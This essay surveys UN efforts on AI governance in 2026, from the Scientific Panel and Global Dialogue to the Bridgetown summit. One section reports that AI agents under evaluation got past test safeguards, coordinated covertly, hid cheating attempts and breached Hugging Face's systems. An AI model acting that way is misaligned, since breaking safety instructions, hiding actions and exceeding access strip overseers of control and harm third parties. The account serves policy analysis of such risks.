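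The following day the General Assembly held a launch meeting for the Dialogue. The United States stayed away, but Microsoft and Meta took part, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke about closing capacity gaps. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, China said AI governance must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". It had made a similar complaint about "exclusive small clubs" in 2023. Iraq, again speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked the Dialogue to tackle disparities in infrastructure and skills. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* noted that delegates left out the military questions the Council had discussed a day earlier.

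### The vote on the Panel

The United States demanded a vote when the Assembly considered the Panel's members on 12 February 2026. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not record a vote. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

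The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" and wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Ukraine supported the Panel and objected only to the Russian nominee, citing links to a state-owned bank. Eight days later, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Kratsios repeated that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI, as the Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported.

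The governments that voted yes asked different things of the scientists. In the UN's meeting summary, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, China asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran wanted developing countries to benefit from its guidance. The European Union and Britain emphasised independence and rigour. Britain also wanted the members to agree and publish rules for handling evidence and disagreement. Nobody in the summary asked the Panel to put loss of control over AI first.

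### A warning in July, and a meeting about access

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment. The Panel's central warning was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The Panel also said that governments need scientific evidence to regulate AI well, but that conclusive evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed.

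In 2023, sceptics of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency pointed to the lack of hard evidence for catastrophic risk. The Panel's point about timing gives governments a reason not to wait for that evidence, though it does not supply it. The UN's earlier Advisory Body had conceded in 2024 that there was reason not to wait, but it left the matter for later.

The report groups its findings into seven domains:

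1. AI science, advances and trajectories
2. applications in science, health, education and agriculture
3. economic implications
4. security, systems and environmental implications
5. human rights, information and democracy
6. cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
7. management, governance and reliability

Many of these subjects would suit a report on development, and they range about as widely as resolution 79/325 required. The headline emphasizes danger more than the list of subjects does. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate, issued the message that accompanied the report, and both had signed the call for red lines. The Panel's members come from all five UN regions, and a large majority of the governments voting, including China's and Russia's, had approved the full list of members, which weakens any objection that alarm was to be expected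 from Bengio and Ressa.

Five days after the report came out, the first annual Dialogue opened in Geneva, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The organisers had presented the Panel's report as a "common scientific starting point" for the Dialogue. The resolution had listed safety first, but the themes proposed on the Dialogue's UN website before the meeting began with opportunities and implications, followed by capacity and access, and then safety.

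Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns analysed the published statements that governments made there and found little common ground on human rights (*Dialogue as Governance*, 2026, on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law). The statement of the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, nor did those of Türkiye, Japan and a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay all wanted AI "grounded in international human rights law".

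Countries don't divide strictly by wealth on this. Japan is on one side and Uruguay on the other, although Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 and China in February. A bloc's joint statement can leave out some members' concerns.

On safety, the three authors found frequent calls for some coordination of rules, but very little about which forum should prevent AI development from threatening peace or security. The recurring theme was universal access to the technology, and governments' ability to set conditions on that access. The authors thought this was the only subject on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments.

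They focused mainly on human rights and did not measure how much each government worried about severe risk. Most delegations had probably also drafted their statements before they could study a report published the previous week, so their emphasis on access doesn't show that they considered the Panel's warning and rejected it. Some of what they asked for, such as the capacity to govern AI, would help a country act on the warning.

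One resolution created both a scientific Panel that stressed danger and a Dialogue among governments that stressed access, and its design partly explains the difference. The Panel's members are responsible for the evidence and speak for themselves, while delegates at the Dialogue speak for governments. Many of those governments have no frontier AI developer to regulate and many citizens without access to the technology, and the resolution had directed delegates to discuss AI with development in view. It also gave neither body the job of turning warnings into rules. The Panel could not recommend rules, and governments will not begin consultations on "common understandings" until the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

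## September to November 2026: loss of control returns to the agenda

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (software that carries out tasks on its own) broke into real outside systems during tests by AI companies. By mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had said that AI development needed to slow down, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had not joined them, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). World leaders were due in New York the following week for the opening of the General Assembly.

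### A press conference and a scientific brief

On 16 September Guterres told reporters that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety". As in June 2023, he was responding to the industry, this time to a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for companies and governments to coordinate a slowdown. Guterres wanted the countries at the frontier to make contact, exchange information and agree on some common guard rails. When a reporter suggested turning the following week's gathering into an AI summit, he said there was no time to prepare one. He thought a serious summit would make sense later, with governments, companies, scientists and civil society.

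He also spoke more strongly than in 2023, when he mostly relayed other people's estimates of the danger and, by October, set the "doomsday scenarios" aside. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), he now named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", along with the climate crisis and deepening inequalities.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced its first thematic brief on 21 September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). The brief served much the same purpose as the early-warning task that governments had dropped from the Panel's draft mandate in 2025. It examines one of the summer's incidents, in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Panel uses "loss of control" to mean that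 people have no dependable way to steer an autonomous AI system, hold it within limits or shut it down.

Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, said that researchers had long warned of three conditions that could together lead to loss of control:

1. a misaligned goal, meaning one that the developers did not intend
2. the capability to pursue it
3. an environment that allows it

All three had occurred together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The agents got past the test's safeguards, coordinated through an internal tool not designed for that purpose, and concealed their attempts to cheat. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

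The Panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, a problem with known remedies. Its more serious lesson was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Stronger security may not be enough against such agents, since they might understand a safeguard and plan around it. The Panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that humans could reliably control AI agents, especially more capable ones.

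It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat that uncertainty as evidence that the systems would stay controllable. That seems about right, because one incident can show that the three conditions can occur together outside a laboratory, but not how often they will or how bad the result would be with stronger systems.

### The call by Norway and Finland

Also on 21 September, the leaders of Norway and Finland published a joint appeal to companies and governments, which appears in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It makes three demands:

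1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain thresholds of capability.

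The third demand revives much of the 2023 idea of an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. OpenAI's founders also wanted thresholds, standards and checks, but their agency could have restricted deployment, while this institution's response would be to convene a meeting. The demand is also only to "explore" such an institution. Still, the UN's Advisory Body found little interest in a new agency among member states in 2024, and two years later a group of them endorsed considering one.

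The first list had 22 signatories, representing 20 states and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). Five represented members of the Group of 77: William Ruto of Kenya, Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa, the prime minister of Singapore, and the foreign ministers of Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates had told the Security Council in 2023 that emerging countries needed light and flexible rules. Its support for mandatory testing suggests that its position has shifted somewhat, though the demand is aimed at frontier developers and not at emerging countries.

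Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported that 32 states and the Commission had backed the call by 20 November. Those states make up about a sixth of the UN's membership and number only four more than signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. The call asks for more than Bletchley did, but the two countries that matter most to its success, the United States and China, were not among its first signatories. Both had signed at Bletchley.

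France was not on the first list either. President Emmanuel Macron hosted a summit that produced a separate text, the Paris Call for AI Security, which both governments and companies could endorse. By 20 November, 17 states and ten AI developers had backed it. Three days later, Macron put the figures at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. He also argued that companies should have to accept the text's principles to gain access to markets, which would give the voluntary text some force if governments acted on it.

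### In the General Assembly and the Security Council

Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate, the annual round of speeches by national leaders. In his speech on 22 September, Guterres proposed work on an AI Risk Management Framework, a set of shared safety measures under independent oversight. Donald Trump, who had called the threat to humanity "a HOAX" the week before, told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said. He also promised to watch the technology closely.

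Other leaders combined safety with demands of their own. According to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), Macron wants every region to have its own computing power and language models, and the ability to audit the systems it uses. He also said France meant to join the race to build frontier models. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of technology companies of running a race without ethical boundaries and bypassing the UN. President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea worried more that AI would deepen inequality, and offered to host a global AI hub.

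The next day France, which held the Security Council's presidency, convened a ministerial briefing. The Council had discussed AI before, but according to the Center on International Cooperation, this was its first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the possible loss of human control. Bengio told the members that they faced a threat none of them could contain alone. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

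Three company heads spoke as well. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) sets out their proposals:

| Speaker | Main concern | What he asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | keeping advanced AI under meaningful human control | common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; fast incident reports; secure channels for sharing threats |
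| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | misuse, such as biological weapons, and loss of control | narrow agreements that every country can support; ways for states to verify commitments; common global tests |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | "asymmetry" between those with powerful AI and everyone else | mandatory sharing of full records of what agents do; more open-source AI |

Amodei's list went well beyond what his company had asked for in 2023, when his co-founder Jack Clark told the Council that nobody had agreed on how to test the most advanced systems. Delangue, whose company was the victim of the breach, warned against fear-based stories and science-fiction imagery, and he saw a danger in leaving capable systems to a few companies and countries. He proposed sharing the technology as well as information about its failures, which puts him closer to the development framing than the other two.

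The United States and China responded with opposing positions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said international dialogue could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance". That month, however, Trump had hosted technology executives as they agreed to a voluntary code of conduct, according to Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026), and the United States reached a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. Washington seems to object more to binding or universal arrangements than to safety measures as such.

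China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned of "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China also wanted more open-source cooperation and public regulation of technology companies. Chinese authorities had issued a third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September, with an updated classification of risks, according to Zhang's *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (2026). China had brought much the same mixture of safety and equal access to the Council in 2023. It also gives up little by supporting a universal role for the UN while the United States is blocking one.

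Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, argued that the Council could not wait for a collapse before organising a defence. He said that a technology affecting war, sovereignty and stability was squarely the Council's business, whereas Ghana and Brazil had preferred in 2023 to take the subject to the General Assembly. He also warned against regulating too much or too little.

### The Bridgetown summit

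The UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, according to 谭 (2026), in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, a Chinese-language report for the Xinhua news agency. The organisers had excluded military AI and planned no negotiated text. A second roundtable covered access, inclusion and linguistic diversity.

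Guterres asked states to develop the AI Risk Management Framework within a year. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what he wanted in it:

- safety measures that all countries have in common
- similar methods of testing
- clear standards and protections
- a minimum of openness from developers
- outside evaluation and oversight of the most advanced models
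- help for every country in carrying all this out

The sixth item is capacity-building, so the proposal covers development as well as safety. Companies would concede the most under the fifth, because outsiders would judge their models. But three days earlier, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, had said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and described it as something countries could use to build their own safety infrastructure. An overseer without binding rules can embarrass a company by publishing what it finds, but can't stop the company from releasing a model. The framework is therefore weaker than the agency Guterres had welcomed in 2023, though perhaps easier to establish.

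The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. It says they proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI, to give each poorer country a basic level of computing power. Guterres had already proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, similar to the one the Advisory Body recommended in 2024.

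A day before the summit, the Panel released a second thematic brief, on capacity-building. It stresses the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages, which can reveal where the systems "fall short or are unsafe". The brief thus treats poor coverage of a language as a safety problem as well as an inconvenience. Within nine weeks, the same scientists had written about agents escaping human control and about languages that AI companies neglect, both of which fall within the Panel's remit.

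### Why a country would want to test AI for itself

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued at the summit that safety and inclusion are inseparable. She said that a state that can't understand or regulate AI systems can't protect its people. Companies in a few countries build the leading models, but people use them everywhere, and they can cause harm anywhere. A developer's tests may not reveal how a model behaves in a Caribbean creole or an African language. Models often perform much worse in these languages and can be less safe. Someone who speaks the language has to check how the model behaves, and someone local has to respond when a system fails. Gill said that high-income countries have a total of 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries have six.

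The Advisory Body had made a similar case in 2024, mostly in general terms, but by 2026 governments were making more specific requests. The Norwegian and Finnish call is for trusted evaluation to be available in every region. Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, led the safety theme at the July Dialogue with Finlay. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), the two asked for independent tests against agreed thresholds before any release. They also wanted a common safety baseline drawn from existing codes, and a trust fund to pay for governments and researchers from poorer countries to take part in the talks.

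I think the argument is sound for systems already on sale. It does much less about the danger in the Panel's first brief.

 

The agents in that case escaped during an evaluation at OpenAI, before any other country had a product to test. A laboratory in Barbados could not have prevented this, although a good response team might have limited the damage if the agents had entered a Barbadian bank. Mottley agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said it had to be a condition of the sale. Such a switch could work for a service that a company runs on its own computers, but it would not stop an agent attacking from abroad or a model that people had already downloaded. A kill switch is harder to apply to the open-source AI that China and Delangue favour, although outsiders can test such AI more easily.

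Spending on capacity is also hard to classify. A regional pool of chips can be used to test models, but also to build them or run a commercial service. A government could therefore fund the Bridgetown proposals generously without making anyone much safer from frontier AI, though poorer countries may still have good reasons to want the chips.

### How much of a return this was

The figure most often cited as evidence of safety's return comes from Gill, who said that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI during the high-level week, up from three in 2017. The comparison starts years before ChatGPT, so it can't show what changed after 2023. It also doesn't separate the fear of losing control of AI from the fear of missing out on it, so a speech like Lee's about unequal benefits could count as much as one about runaway agents.

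The requests for verification are better evidence. In 2023 mostly company founders and researchers pushed for inspection. The Secretary-General was sympathetic, but most governments were guarded. In 2026 heads of government from Europe, Africa and Asia asked the UN's members to consider an institution that could help verify what developers do. Few of them needed to sign, and several lead countries that had more often asked for access at the UN.

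But they have committed themselves to very little. The calls are voluntary, and the Norwegian and Finnish text asks for "mandatory" testing without saying who would enforce it. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the appeals on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, but wanted every country to go much further. His proposals include licences before development and release, criminal liability for executives, a halt to AI systems that improve themselves, and a market ban for companies that fail basic safety requirements. A small country would find these hard to impose alone, but a large group of countries could use access to its markets as leverage without American consent. Macron's remark about market access may therefore matter more than the wording of the Paris Call.

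Guterres raised a wide range of concerns about AI in his speech to the Security Council on 24 November. He said states should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate and verify its risks. He compared AI companies with the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants, whom governments hold to account. But according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), the three dangers to peace he singled out were AI on the battlefield, AI-driven falsehoods, and an uncontrolled race for advantage and resources. That list did not include autonomous systems escaping their developers' control, which was the subject of the Panel's September brief. He also warned about an "AI divide".

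None of the autumn's three calls is a General Assembly text, and on 24 November Guterres still spoke of "working toward" the framework. His term ends in December, so his successor will inherit the one-year deadline. The second Dialogue, in May 2027, falls about halfway through that year. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want a formal way to bring the Panel's evidence into those talks by then, because the scientists and diplomats still work in separate processes.
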